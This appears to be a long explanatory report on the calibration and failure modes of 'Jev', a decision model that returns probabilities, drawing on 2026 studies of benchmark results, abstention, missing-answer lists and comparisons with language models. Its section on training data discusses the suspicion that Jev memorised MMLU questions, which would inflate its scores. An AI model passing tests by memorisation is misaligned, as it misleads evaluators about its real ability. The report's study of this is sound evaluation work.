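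### Two-thirds right at 0.9

A less favourable result comes from a test of search relevance. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked Jev how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a four-level scale, and compared its probabilities with grades from human assessors at TREC, a long-running programme for testing search systems. A passage counted as relevant only if it at least partly answered the query. Being on the right topic wasn't enough, and the question given to Jev included this rule.

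The main test used 2,786 pairs of queries and passages. When Jev gave a pair a probability above 0.9, the passage was relevant only 66% of the time. The figure was 64% for FLAN-UL2, an older language model, and 42% for MiniLM, a small model built for ranking search results.

Jev was the only model to give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. It did so for 1,006 pairs and was wrong on 158 of them. The logarithmic score would be infinite for such errors, so the researchers treated 0 as one in a million. Even with this change, the 158 errors account for about 60% of Jev's total penalty.

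Zhuang and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier. They fitted the two numbers on 2,257 pairs from TREC's 2019 test and used them unchanged on the 2021 test, which has new queries and a new collection of passages. Jev's ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.100 and its Brier score from 0.213 to 0.147. The correction didn't change the order of the passages, so much of the error had been in the size of Jev's numbers rather than in its ranking.

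Using the corrected probabilities to decide how many passages to return for each query gave an F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.506 for always returning ten. On four further collections, which included news and medical articles, the correction worsened calibration, raising Jev's average ECE from 0.175 to 0.206.

The wording of the question also affected the results. A simpler question with only two levels of relevance worsened the uncorrected Brier score from 0.213 to 0.322. After the researchers fitted a separate correction for each wording, the scores were 0.147 and 0.156. A user who rewrites a question should therefore fit the correction again, even if the new question seems to mean the same thing.

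### When the true probability is known

A benchmark label records the right answer but not how probable it was. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) avoids this limit with problems written so that their true probabilities follow from the numbers in them. The dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, contains 92 problems in 365 versions. The easiest state a probability, while others give counts or require a calculation, such as using Bayes' rule to update a probability on new evidence. The question is always whether some event A is true.

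Porcedda asked every question as a Noul, as a Choice between "True" and "False", and as a Score on a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true". He averaged ten repeats and measured how far the result was from the true probability. The average error was 0.082 for Noul, 0.114 for Score and 0.236 for Choice. All three formats used the same problems, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain the gap. When the true probability was 0.5 or more, Choice tended to give "True" a very high value.

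Porcedda's explanation is that Jev internally divides its probability among "true", "false" and "uncertain", and that a Choice answer leaves out "uncertain". Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for true, 0.23 for false and 0.37 for uncertain. The first two are then rescaled to add up to 1, so "True" gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63. A program would then treat A as probably true, although Jev gave "true" a probability of only 0.40 internally.

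He estimated the size of the uncertain part from Jev's Score answers and used it to correct the Choice answers, which cut their average error from 0.236 to 0.120. The correction wasn't fitted to the true probabilities, so the improvement isn't circular. But the improvement doesn't show that a hidden "uncertain" value exists, since any process that pushes probabilities above 0.5 towards 1 would produce a similar curve. For example, Jev's Choice probabilities may represent its confidence about which answer is the better bet. If an event has a 70% chance, "True" is clearly the better bet, so a model could give it a probability close to 1.

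Jev's median accuracy in the paper rose from 0.771 to 0.978 when Porcedda let it answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. This made the test much easier, because the ranges were 0.29 wide on average and an answer counted as wrong only if the truth lay outside the range. Porcedda then measured the error as the distance from the truth to the nearest end of the range.

### Do a statement and its negation add up to one?

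They nearly do. The average gap of 0.064 that Li and colleagues found comes from 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. In the first set, the labels were that one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, Jev had to answer separately whether it applied, whether it didn't, and whether one of the other two did.

Jev's answers vary slightly when a user repeats a request, but this would account for a gap of only about 0.013. Most of the remaining gap came from Jev's tendency to agree with simple statements. Since one label in three is right, the average probability for "the label is X" should be 0.333, but Jev's was 0.380. In 31 of the 480 pairs, Jev gave more than 0.5 to both the statement and its negation, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted a contradiction. When the researchers read Qwen's token probabilities,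 they found the opposite fault, with Qwen rejecting both in 196 pairs.

The gaps were largest when Jev's probability for the statement was between 0.3 and 0.7, averaging 0.142. They averaged 0.018 when it was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, so users who act only on confident answers will rarely see contradictory ones. Combining question types will cause more trouble, because the Noul and Choice probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the Noul probabilities to add up to 1 didn't reduce the difference.

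This kind of test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so anyone can run it on their own data. But it can't establish that the probabilities are correct, because a model that gave one-third to every label would pass perfectly even though its probabilities were uninformative.

### Why these results are compatible

Choice questions gave the lowest ECE in one study and the largest errors in another, partly because the researchers compared the probabilities with different things. If a model gives 0.95 to whichever answer the evidence favours, its calibration depends on how often that answer is right. Film reviews usually leave little doubt, so the favoured answer might be right 95% of the time, and the model would be calibrated. When a ball is drawn from an urn that is 70% red, "red" is right only 70% of the time, so 0.95 is too high by 0.25. Deußer and colleagues mostly tested questions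 like the film reviews, and Porcedda tested only questions like the urn. Questions about a support ticket are usually closer to the film reviews, while forecasting whether a customer will leave is closer to predicting the colour of the ball.

Wrong labels can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose a model answers 97% of yes-or-no questions correctly and gives each answer a probability of 0.97, but the dataset has the wrong label for one question in five. Its answers would match the labels only about 78% of the time (0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.2), and its ECE would be 0.19 even though its probabilities were right. This may explain part of Jev's poor result on Emotion, whose creators took the labels from hashtags. Gemma was far behind Jev on most hard tasks but came within two points of it on Emotion, as one would expect if wrong labels limited all three models' scores.

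The difficulty with search results comes more from relevance having no single definition than from wrong labels. The TREC assessors strictly separated passages that answer a query from those only related to it, and Jev's standard seems to be looser. The candidate passages also came from a keyword search, so even the irrelevant ones shared words with the query.

Other tests confirm that one calibration figure doesn't apply to every use. Brom and Weigang measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076 to 0.171 for Jev in new domains, well above the pooled figure of 0.028. *TypedBench* (2026) found that the same decision model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and it recommends a separate correction for each question. In the same study, rewording a rule changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

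The type of question may also explain the conflict noted earlier over whether Jev ever gives a probability of exactly 0. All 4,320 yes-or-no answers that Li and colleagues collected were between 0.01 and 0.99, while the zeros in the search study came from a Score question. Jev may have a minimum of 0.01 for yes-or-no questions but not for other types.

### Did Jev see the test questions during training?

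A high score on a public benchmark can reflect memory instead of ability, because a model's training text may include the questions and answers. Deußer and colleagues suspect that this happened with Jev on MMLU. TypeSafe warns that Jev is bad at arithmetic, and Jev can't write out intermediate steps. Yet it got 94.3% of MMLU's calculation-heavy questions right, including 96.0% in abstract algebra and 99.0% in college physics, compared with 91.3% of the other questions.

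As one would expect, the two language models did worse on calculation-heavy questions than on the rest. Qwen got 74.7% of the calculation-heavy questions and 83.0% of the others, while Gemma got 54.6% and 69.8%. Jev also did worse on calculation on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and got only 59.6% in high-school mathematics. Jev's weaker Chinese can't explain this, because it would lower its scores in every subject, not reverse their order.

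The researchers tried two simple checks for memorization. First, they moved every answer to a different letter, in case Jev had learned which letter was correct for each question. Its accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Then they removed the questions and left only the subject and the four options, and accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So Jev hadn't memorized letters or sets of options, but it could still have memorized questions together with the text of their answers, which neither check can detect. Changing the numbers in each problem would be a better test, because a model that had memorized the old answer would get the new problem wrong. Deußer and colleagues left this for later work. They consider exposure in training the most plausible explanation, and they advise caution about other old English benchmarks too.

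Prior exposure to benchmark questions would also make Jev look better calibrated than it is. If Jev has memorized an answer, it can give that answer a probability near 1 and be right, which lowers its ECE. This benefit would disappear on a company's own tickets, which were never in any benchmark. The possibility of exposure makes the link between high accuracy and low ECE across the 37 datasets harder to interpret. Public leaderboards that use old questions have the same weakness.

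New questions can avoid this problem. The random games of Yang and colleagues can't have been in the training data, and Jev was right in every game where one action was best whatever the opponent did. This is good evidence that Jev has real ability on simple judgements, and the 33% in the misleading games is good evidence of a real limit. Li and colleagues compared 19 medical questions from Jevals' public test set with 41 that aren't in it. Jev was slightly more consistent on the public questions, with a gap of 0.027 compared with 0.040 on the others, but the samples are too small to show whether it had been exposed to the public ones.

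TypeSafe could settle much of this by disclosing what it trained on, but so far it has not. TypeSafe AI's *Jev: For the builders AND dreamers* (2026) says that the company dislikes public benchmarks and guards its own test questions closely. Secrecy is a sensible way to keep the questions out of training data, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the results. The company says that its internal measure is probably biased towards its own models and urges users to run their own tests.

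### Version 1.14

The same post announced Jev 1.14.0 in October 2026. TypeSafe described the changes as small improvements to everything and expected the largest gain in languages other than English. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026), an early test of 67 systems on 43 tasks, most of them in Arabic, found a small overall improvement, with an average score of 69.2 for version 1.14.0 against 68.8 for version 1.13.0. The new version came sixth, 2.6 points behind the language model Gemma-4-31B, and did slightly worse than the old one on knowledge questions and on rating.

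*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) also compares both versions with language models, and notes that the systems differ in training and interface. A gap in their scores therefore can't show which difference caused it.

Most of the calibration results above apply only to version 1.13. TypeSafe planned to move users who request the latest Jev to 1.14.0 a week after the announcement, and any threshold or correction they fitted to the old version needs to be checked again. Deußer and colleagues have published their code and all of Jev's responses, so rerunning the same 346,009 requests on the new version would show what changed and would probably cost about ten dollars.

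## When does a decision model give a confident wrong answer?

In most of the tests described so far, the right answer was on the list of options, but in real use it may not be. A support desk may receive a message that no team handles, and a program that matches payments to invoices may receive a payment for an invoice it doesn't have. A language model may make something up in these cases. A decision model can't, but it may give a high probability to an option that doesn't fit, which is the closest it can come to confabulation.

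### Why the probabilities can't show that nothing fits

As explained earlier, softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' scores, so lowering every score by the same amount $c$ changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_i-c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the earlier example, the payout ticket scored 5 for billing, 3 for technical and 1 for account. Suppose the next message is a job application, which none of the three teams handles, and every score is 10 points lower. The table compares the Choice probabilities with those that separate yes/no questions would return from the same scores. This is only an illustration, because Jev would compute new scores for each question.

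| Team | Score: payout ticket | Score: job application | Choice probability for both | Yes/no: payout ticket | Yes/no: job application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 5 | −5 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Technical | 3 | −7 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Account | 1 | −9 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |

A Choice question can produce a confident wrong answer when none of its options fits, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, a program that uses a Choice question to pick a team sends a job application to billing with a probability of 0.87, even though no team fits. If the program asks a separate yes/no question about each team, the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low and the program can detect that no team fits.

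The other remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. If its score were always 0, its probability would be 0.006 for the payout ticket and 0.99 for the job application. But the model has to compute that score from the input, as it does for any other option. This is harder than scoring "billing", because "none of these" is right only if every other option is wrong.

### Lists without a right answer

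*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev on lists that contained no correct choice, with and without a "none of the above" option. The lists came from three datasets: MetaTool, where the model chooses the software tool that a request needs; HotpotQA, where it chooses the passages that support an answer; and ECtHR, where it chooses the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state violated.

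| Options on the list, all wrong | Jev's average top probability without "none" | How often Jev chose "none" when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Random HotpotQA passages | 0.58 | 100% |
| HotpotQA passages on related subjects | 0.61 | 84% |
| Random MetaTool tools | 0.78 | 95% |
| ECtHR articles, where the state violated none | 0.83 | 37% |

When the listed options included neither the right answer nor "none", Jev was always wrong, yet its average top probability was as high as 0.83. On ECtHR cases with exactly one violated article, Jev was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. Good calibration on questions that have a right answer is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when the right answer is missing from the list.

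Adding a "none" option worked almost perfectly when the other options were obviously irrelevant, but badly on the human rights cases, where choosing it amounts to deciding the whole case. The two other decision models in the study did worse on these cases, choosing "none" in 7% and 17% of them. One of the two, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can also refuse to answer, in which case it returns no probabilities and no reason. It refused 46% of the lists made of random choices, so a developer can build in a way to decline that doesn't depend on the user's list.

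The results for routing are encouraging. CLINC150 is a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, with 150 topics and an "out of scope" option for everything else. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev recognized 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests and sent the rest to topics where they didn't belong. Of the requests it labelled out of scope, 94.1% really were.

The most lopsided result comes from an arithmetic test in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026), which gave Jev 100 sums of the form a + b − c, each with three possible results and a "none" option. Jev chose the right result 99% of the time when it was listed, but chose "none" only 7% of the time when it wasn't. For example, the options for 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, were 642, 639, 644 and "none", and Jev chose 639.

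Jev had enough information to reject these lists. When the researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each number, it correctly rejected all three in 99% of cases. When they asked the same questions as Choices between "true" and "false", it did so in 27%. This fits Porcedda's finding, described earlier, that Jev overstates "True" in Choice questions.

The failure seems to occur only when a Choice question requires a calculation. When Zhong and colleagues supplied the result of the sum, Jev rejected every list that lacked it. Jev also made no errors on 64 questions about refund policy, with or without the right answer on the list. Rewording "none" as "other" or "none of the above" made almost no difference. Jev did better when the listed numbers were further from the right answer. In a set of inventory problems, it rejected 20% of the lists whose numbers were off by 1 to 5, and 88%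 of those off by about 200.

The medical results are less extreme. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions that call for clinical judgement. Jev's accuracy fell from 78% to 66%. Among the questions it had originally answered correctly, it chose a wrong answer about 30% of the time. Jev may therefore have answered some of the original questions correctly by picking the best option on the list, without recognizing that option as right. The language models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B scored 68% and 66% on the altered questions, about the same as Jev.

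In law, Jev also made the opposite mistake, rejecting every listed answer when one was right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, and asked which of five holdings (legal conclusions) the passage cited the case for. The models could also answer "none", which Demir made correct for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case. Jev 1.14 chose a wrong holding for 30% of these 1,670 passages, compared with 38% to 86% for six language models. But when the right holding was listed, Jev chose "none" for 26% of the passages, while every language model did so for less than 8%.

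Jev's rate of wrong citations is therefore low partly because it generally chooses "none" readily on this task. The three other decision models chose a wrong holding in 41% to 61% of the altered passages, so the format alone doesn't make a model cautious.

Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. A decision model can make the same error even if every case it can choose from is real.

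### Questions that can't be answered

Jev seems to be much worse at choosing "I don't know", which is a statement about its own knowledge, than "none of these", which means that every option is wrong. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026) gave Jev 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each question had four ordinary answers, "none of the above", and "I don't know or cannot answer". The set included 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist, for which the correct response was "I don't know or cannot answer".

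On questions about an imaginary organ, Jev chose one of the ordinary answers 52 times, "none of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. The benchmark counts the "none of the above" answers as errors, though it is reasonable to reject every listed treatment for an organ that doesn't exist. The 52 ordinary answers are the clearest parallel to a language model describing a nonexistent organ.

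The set had 162 unanswerable questions, including some with missing or garbled information. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did so for 8.6% when it could reason before answering and 4.3% when it couldn't. However, when "none of the above" was the right answer, GPT-6 Sol with reasoning recognized this 74% of the time, compared with 54% for Jev.

Neither model was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier research, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing "I don't know" from 4% to between 44% and 52%. Nobody has reported the same test on Jev.

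Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't examine whether Jev's probabilities were low on the unanswerable questions, so some of the 52 answers may not have been confident. Across the whole examination, Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to only 14% of its wrong answers, while GPT-6 Sol with reasoning stated at least 0.9 for 76% of its wrong answers. Jev's probabilities were much less useful for spotting errors on a harder set of 915 diagnostic cases, where about one in four of the diagnoses it gave a probability of 0.9 or more were wrong.

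Other studies also found that Jev rarely abstains. When Du and colleagues added an "abstain" option to 2,501 medical questions, Jev used it for about 4.5% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was at most half a point higher than its accuracy on the full set without the option. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) let Jev hand questions to a stronger model. It did so for 1.6% of 738 realistic questions and for only 3 of the 40 that it got wrong.

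This may be partly because programs usually take the option with the highest probability, so they choose "I don't know" only when it is the most likely option. But doubt can be large enough to matter well before that point. In Porcedda's earlier example, with 0.40 for "true", 0.23 for "false" and 0.37 for "uncertain", a program would choose "true" even if "uncertain" were on the list.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and asking a person costs 45. The chance that the statement is true could be from 0.40 to 0.77, depending on how the probability given to "uncertain" is split between true and false. The worst-case expected cost is 60 for acting as if the statement were true and 77 for acting as if it were false. A cautious program should ask a person, since that costs less than either, even though "uncertain" had only the second-highest probability.

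Jev does abstain sensibly when the text itself shows that a question doesn't apply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with human raters on how well a chatbot recovered from errors in 25 conversations. Jev abstained on all seven conversations where at least two people had answered "not applicable", on seven of the eight where one had, and on three of the ten where nobody had. It answered "no" for the other eight and was wrong every time.

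### When the input or the options mislead

A decision model can also be wrong because its input is wrong. Programs often add a summary to the state, such as a note of a customer's current plan, so that the model doesn't have to process a long history. If the customer changed plans yesterday and the note is a week old, the note contradicts the rest of the state.

Yang, Li and colleagues tested Jev on dated logs in which users join and leave projects. Jev could always find what one user did on a given day, in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. When they asked which projects the user belonged to at the end, after 16 changes, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Most of its wrong answers had been true earlier in the log. Jev made no errors when the researchers removed other users' entries, so interference from those entries caused the errors.

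When Jev was also given a correct one-line summary of the user's projects, it answered every question correctly. When the summary missed the last change, Jev usually gave the outdated answer, even though the log contradicted it. Among questions that listed the outdated answer as an option, Jev chose it 68% of the time with the shortest logs and 93% of the time with the longest.

Jev's confidence gave a useful warning in only one of these situations. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figure was 0.83 for errors Jev made without a summary, 0.53 after a stale summary, and 0.26 in logs with only two changes. In those two-change logs, Jev tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

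An option's name can mislead the model too. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* used 1,200 yes-or-no questions from tasks such as checking invoices and sorting security alerts. Each option had a name and a definition, for example "yes: a human should inspect this run". The researchers swapped the definitions and stated the new ones in the input, so "yes" now meant that nobody needed to inspect the run. A model that follows the definitions should switch its answer to the other name.

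Jev's answer changed in meaning for 32.5% of the questions after the swap. With the names "0" and "1", or "A" and "B", about 2% changed, close to the 1.3% that changed when the researchers repeated a run. The swap also made Jev's ranking of the cases less accurate. The chance that a true case scored above a false one fell from 0.82 to 0.58, so no threshold could have restored the original performance.

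Few users would define "yes" as "no", but they could easily create a milder conflict. A company might call a team "billing" and say in the definition that another team handles failed payouts. If the model gives the name more weight than the definition, it will still send a failed-payout ticket to billing. The study didn't test conflicts this mild, and the effect varies with the words. Swapping the definitions of "negative" and "positive" changed only 4% of Jev's decisions.

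### What a threshold catches, and what else helps

A probability threshold can filter out a wrong answer only if the model gives that answer a lower probability than it gives most right answers. That is true of only some of these failures.

| Cause of the error | Would a threshold catch it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Jev loses track of a long history | Often | A threshold, or code that works out the current state |
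| The list has no right answer and no "none" option | Unreliably | A "none" option, or a yes/no question for each option |
| "None" is on the list but loses | Often, if the threshold applies to "none" | A limit for "none" tuned to the task |
| A difficult diagnosis | Only partly | A more capable model, or a person |
| A stale summary | No | Checking the summary first |
| A name that conflicts with its definition | No | Neutral names |

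In the arithmetic study, Jev often gave "none" a little more probability when the right number was missing, but not enough to make it the top answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore rejected the list whenever "none" had a probability of at least 0.03, a threshold they had chosen using 20 other problems. Correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists with the right number fell only from 99% to 97%. The tradeoff was worse for purchase totals, where correct rejections rose from 24% to 79% but accuracy on lists with the right total fell from 94% to 86%.

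The limit has to suit the task. On the legal questions, Jev already chose "none" too often when the right holding was present, and a limit of 0.03 would worsen this. Demir found that the probability of "none" still separated the two kinds of passage fairly well, with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, so a law firm could choose its own balance between wrong citations and unnecessary checks.

A confidence threshold can't filter out wrong answers that have a probability of exactly 1. In the medical tests by Du and colleagues, Jev 1.13 gave a probability of exactly 1 to 1,819 of its 8,742 answers, and 102 of those were wrong. The researchers also tried asking a yes/no question about each option and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With this method, no answer had a probability of 1, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

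The method also ranked correct answers higher. Among the 5% of answers with the highest probabilities, accuracy rose from about 95% to over 99%, though the gain was much smaller among the top 25%. Two families of open models ranked answers less accurately with the same method. Rescaling also loses the main advantage of yes/no questions, which is that every answer can get a low probability. If three answers have probabilities of 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005, rescaling raises the first to 0.90. A program should check whether all the probabilities are low before it rescales them.

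A decision model can also reject too much when it answers yes/no questions. Munot asked which of ten passages supported the answer to "who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?" The answer required two of the passages, which gave the players' birth dates. When asked about each passage separately, Jev gave those two passages probabilities of 0.31 and 0.14, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all ten. When asked instead whether each passage answered part of the question, Jev gave the two passages probabilities of 0.63 and 0.52.

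The loss of accuracy from asking separate questions seems to depend on the task. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a loss of about nine percentage points, while the medical study found none. It also found that Jev's options affect one another, which Hume's analysis had left open. Every option added to a Choice question changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest alternative. Users should therefore remove options that mean nearly the same thing before setting a threshold, and keep the list fixed afterwards.

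Neutral option names are a low-risk precaution with Jev, whose accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was about the same with "A" and "B" as with "yes" and "no". But they aren't safe for every model. On questions with more than two options, replacing the names with letters cut the accuracy of Laya, one of the open models, from 56% to 28%, according to *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*.

A second model can catch the first model's confident errors, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%. But the share of passages that went to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

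Training a model to hand over difficult questions reduces its own errors but hardly helps when the input is bad. Yang, Li and colleagues trained three open decision models to do this, using questions that a copy of each model had got wrong. On realistic questions, the share of errors that the models handed over rose from under a quarter to almost half for two of them, and from 22% to 35% for the third. When a stale summary caused the errors, the share rose from 0% to between 3% and 9%.

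Asking the decision model to check the summary isn't enough either. In logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Jev rejected 70% of the stale summaries when asked about them directly. Qwen3.8-27B rejected 74% when it had to answer at once, and 95% when it could write out its reasoning first.

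## Can an ordinary language model do the same job?

A support desk could also give the payout ticket and its list of teams to an ordinary language model and ask it to name one team. If the language model chose as well as Jev and its probabilities were as reliable, the benefit of a decision model would come from restricting the task to a list and would not require a new architecture. Several research groups have tested this since September 2026, some by comparing Jev with language models on the same questions and others by turning freely available language models into decision models.

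### Three ways to get an answer with a probability

The simplest method is to constrain the output. The software running the model blocks every token that would break the required format, but the user gets a bare answer with no probability. Asking the same question ten times and counting how often each answer appears gives a rough probability, but it costs ten times as much. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites research in which probabilities estimated by repeated sampling were poorly calibrated for GPT-4 and other chatbot models of its time.

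A constraint can also hide a prompt that isn't working. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B to label 945 tweets as positive, neutral or negative without showing it any examples, it answered 941 of them in full sentences. A constraint would have forced a label every time, but the model probably gave all three labels a very low probability of being the next token.

The option readout, which Deußer and colleagues used for Qwen and Gemma, does provide probabilities. The program divides the next-token probability of each option's letter by the total for all the letters:

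$$p_k = \frac{P(\ell_k)}{\sum_j P(\ell_j)}$$

Suppose the model gives A (billing) 0.60, B (technical) 0.16 and C (account) 0.04, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens outside the list. Dividing each of the three by their total, 0.80, gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. With a good prompt, almost nothing falls outside the list. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, measured a total of 99.99% for Gemma 4 31B. The total is worth checking because the *AnyJev Technical Report* describes a case in which a formatting mistake reduced it to zero for one model, and the answers still looked plausible.

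The main practical obstacle is that many companies hide token probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns only the five most probable tokens for its model GPT-6 Luna, so some levels on a nine-point scale get no probability. OpenAI returns no probabilities if the model reasons before answering, and Anthropic never returns any. Users of open models, whose weights anyone can download, don't have this problem.

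The third method is to ask the model to write its probabilities, such as "billing 0.8, technical 0.15, account 0.05". This works with any language model, and the model can reason first. But the numbers are generated text, so they need not match how often the model is right. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared written probabilities with Jev's on about 11,000 questions from 36 datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.053 for Jev, 0.116 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.170 for Qwen3.8-27B when both language models answered without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen's ECE fell to 0.101.

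The ranking reversed on 100 questions whose true probabilities could be calculated from counts in the text. The most likely of four options had a true probability of 36% on average, but Jev gave it 89%. Qwen's written probability for that option was off by about 3 percentage points without reasoning and 0.1 with it. Written probabilities may therefore be better for questions about odds, which fits Porcedda's results for Jev's Choice questions.

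### Letters and positions

An option readout can favour a letter or a place in the list, regardless of the ticket's content. *AnyJev*, a paper mostly by Nokia researchers, found that language models tend to prefer "Yes" to "No" and earlier letters to later ones. Eleven models sorted bank customers' questions and newsgroup posts, with 20 options for each task. Reversing the order of the options changed about a third of the answers.

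Their remedy for position bias is to ask the question once for each option, moving the list along by one place each time, so that every option appears in every position. Suppose billing has a score of 0, technical has 0.5, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 1:

| Order of the list | Billing's score | Technical's score | Probability of billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing first | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
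| Technical first | 0 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Average of both scores | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |

In the first two rows, the answer depends on the order of the options, but the average gives the same 0.38 as the scores without the bonus. Averaging over all the rotations removes the bonus whenever option $i$ in position $j$ has a score of $c_i + b_j$, because every option gets the same total bonus, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax.

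In practice, averaging did not remove all of the bias. Reversing the list still changed 14% of the answers on the banking task and 18% on the newsgroups. But accuracy rose for all eleven models on both tasks, from an average of 66.5% to 73.7% for banking and from 60.9% to 66.8% for newsgroups. The method needs one run per option, though a rule for stopping early roughly doubled the speed on a question with 18 options.

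*AnyJev* can also correct for a model's bias towards a particular letter by dividing each letter's probability by its average over many unlabelled inputs. This can reduce accuracy when a letter's average is high because most tickets really belong to that team. On a separate test of 46,320 decisions, the correction lowered one model's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%.

Blocking attention between the options would remove position bias at its source, but the models seem to rely on comparing them. When *AnyJev* tested this with 18 options, accuracy fell from 63% to 4%, no better than guessing. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, TypeSafe warns in its documentation that Jev also leans towards the first option of a Choice question.

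### What chat training did to the probabilities

Pretraining uses a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when a language model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Chat training instead rewards whole replies, and it made earlier models less well calibrated. In the best-known case, GPT-4 (2023), the expected calibration error on part of the MMLU exam questions rose from 0.007 before chat training to 0.074 after it, according to OpenAI figures that Denney and DiGiuseppe cite.

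One explanation from 2025 for chat models' overconfidence is that the reward models used to train them tend to score confident replies higher, regardless of quality. When chat models were asked to write their confidence, the numbers they gave sometimes had half the calibration error of their answer probabilities. But reasoning models often state a confidence above 85% for wrong answers.

Some current models are still overconfident. To correct Gemma 4 31B on Choice questions, Geuter and colleagues needed a temperature of 6.0, high enough to turn a probability of 0.9999 into 0.82 when there are two options. Yet the chat-trained Gemma was a much better decision model than the version with only pretraining, scoring 78.9 versus 64.0 on their combined measure of accuracy and calibration with the same simple prompt. Chat training made the probabilities too extreme, which adjusting the temperature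 can largely fix, but it also taught the model to answer the question.

Training language models to give better probabilities has worked well in 2026. Duan and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B reason about each training question, then trained its immediate first-token probabilities to match the answer distribution it reached after reasoning. This required no labelled answers or stronger teacher model. The resulting model, SII-Decision-27B, answers in a single pass, and its accuracy on their benchmark was 79.2%, about the same as Qwen's with reasoning (79.5%) and well above Qwen's without (73.8%). Its ECE was 0.015, less than a third of Jev's. Qwen's was 0.170, but part of the improvement over Qwen may come from reading the probabilities directly instead of asking the model to write them out.

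Geuter and colleagues trained four open models on 261,561 decisions, using ordinary supervised learning with cross-entropy. On six general-knowledge benchmarks, this cut Gemma 4 31B's ECE from 0.110 to 0.035. On other public datasets, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.077 to 0.062, but Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 0.052 to 0.064. Neither group used reinforcement learning, so good calibration doesn't depend on a method like TypeSafe's RLCD.

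### Seven political science studies

Denney and DiGiuseppe reran seven published studies with Jev 1.13, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, running the last two without reasoning. In five of the studies, the models judged texts such as tweets, party manifestos and reports of terrorist attacks. In the other two, they had to answer from memory. For example, given only the names of two European parties, they had to say which is further to the right. The researchers scored the answers mainly against the judgements of human coders and experts.

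No model was best on every task. Luna was best at recognizing tweets about content moderation, with 84.2% right on the 2023 tweets, compared with 79.6% for Qwen and 76.2% for Jev. Jev was slightly better than Luna at classifying 37,709 terrorist attacks, with 71.5% right compared with 70.9%, while Qwen got 68.0%. Jev also came closest to experts' ratings of democracy in 171 countries, with an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for Luna and 0.59 for Qwen. But those ratings were public before any of the three models was released, so the models may have learned some of them in training.

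Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparison with Luna supported TypeSafe's claim that Jev is better calibrated. They tested both models on eight tasks with human labels, four of them from outside the seven studies. They asked each question once and read Luna's answers from its token probabilities. Jev had a lower ECE on all eight tasks. Luna was often far too certain. When the models compared parties, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's.

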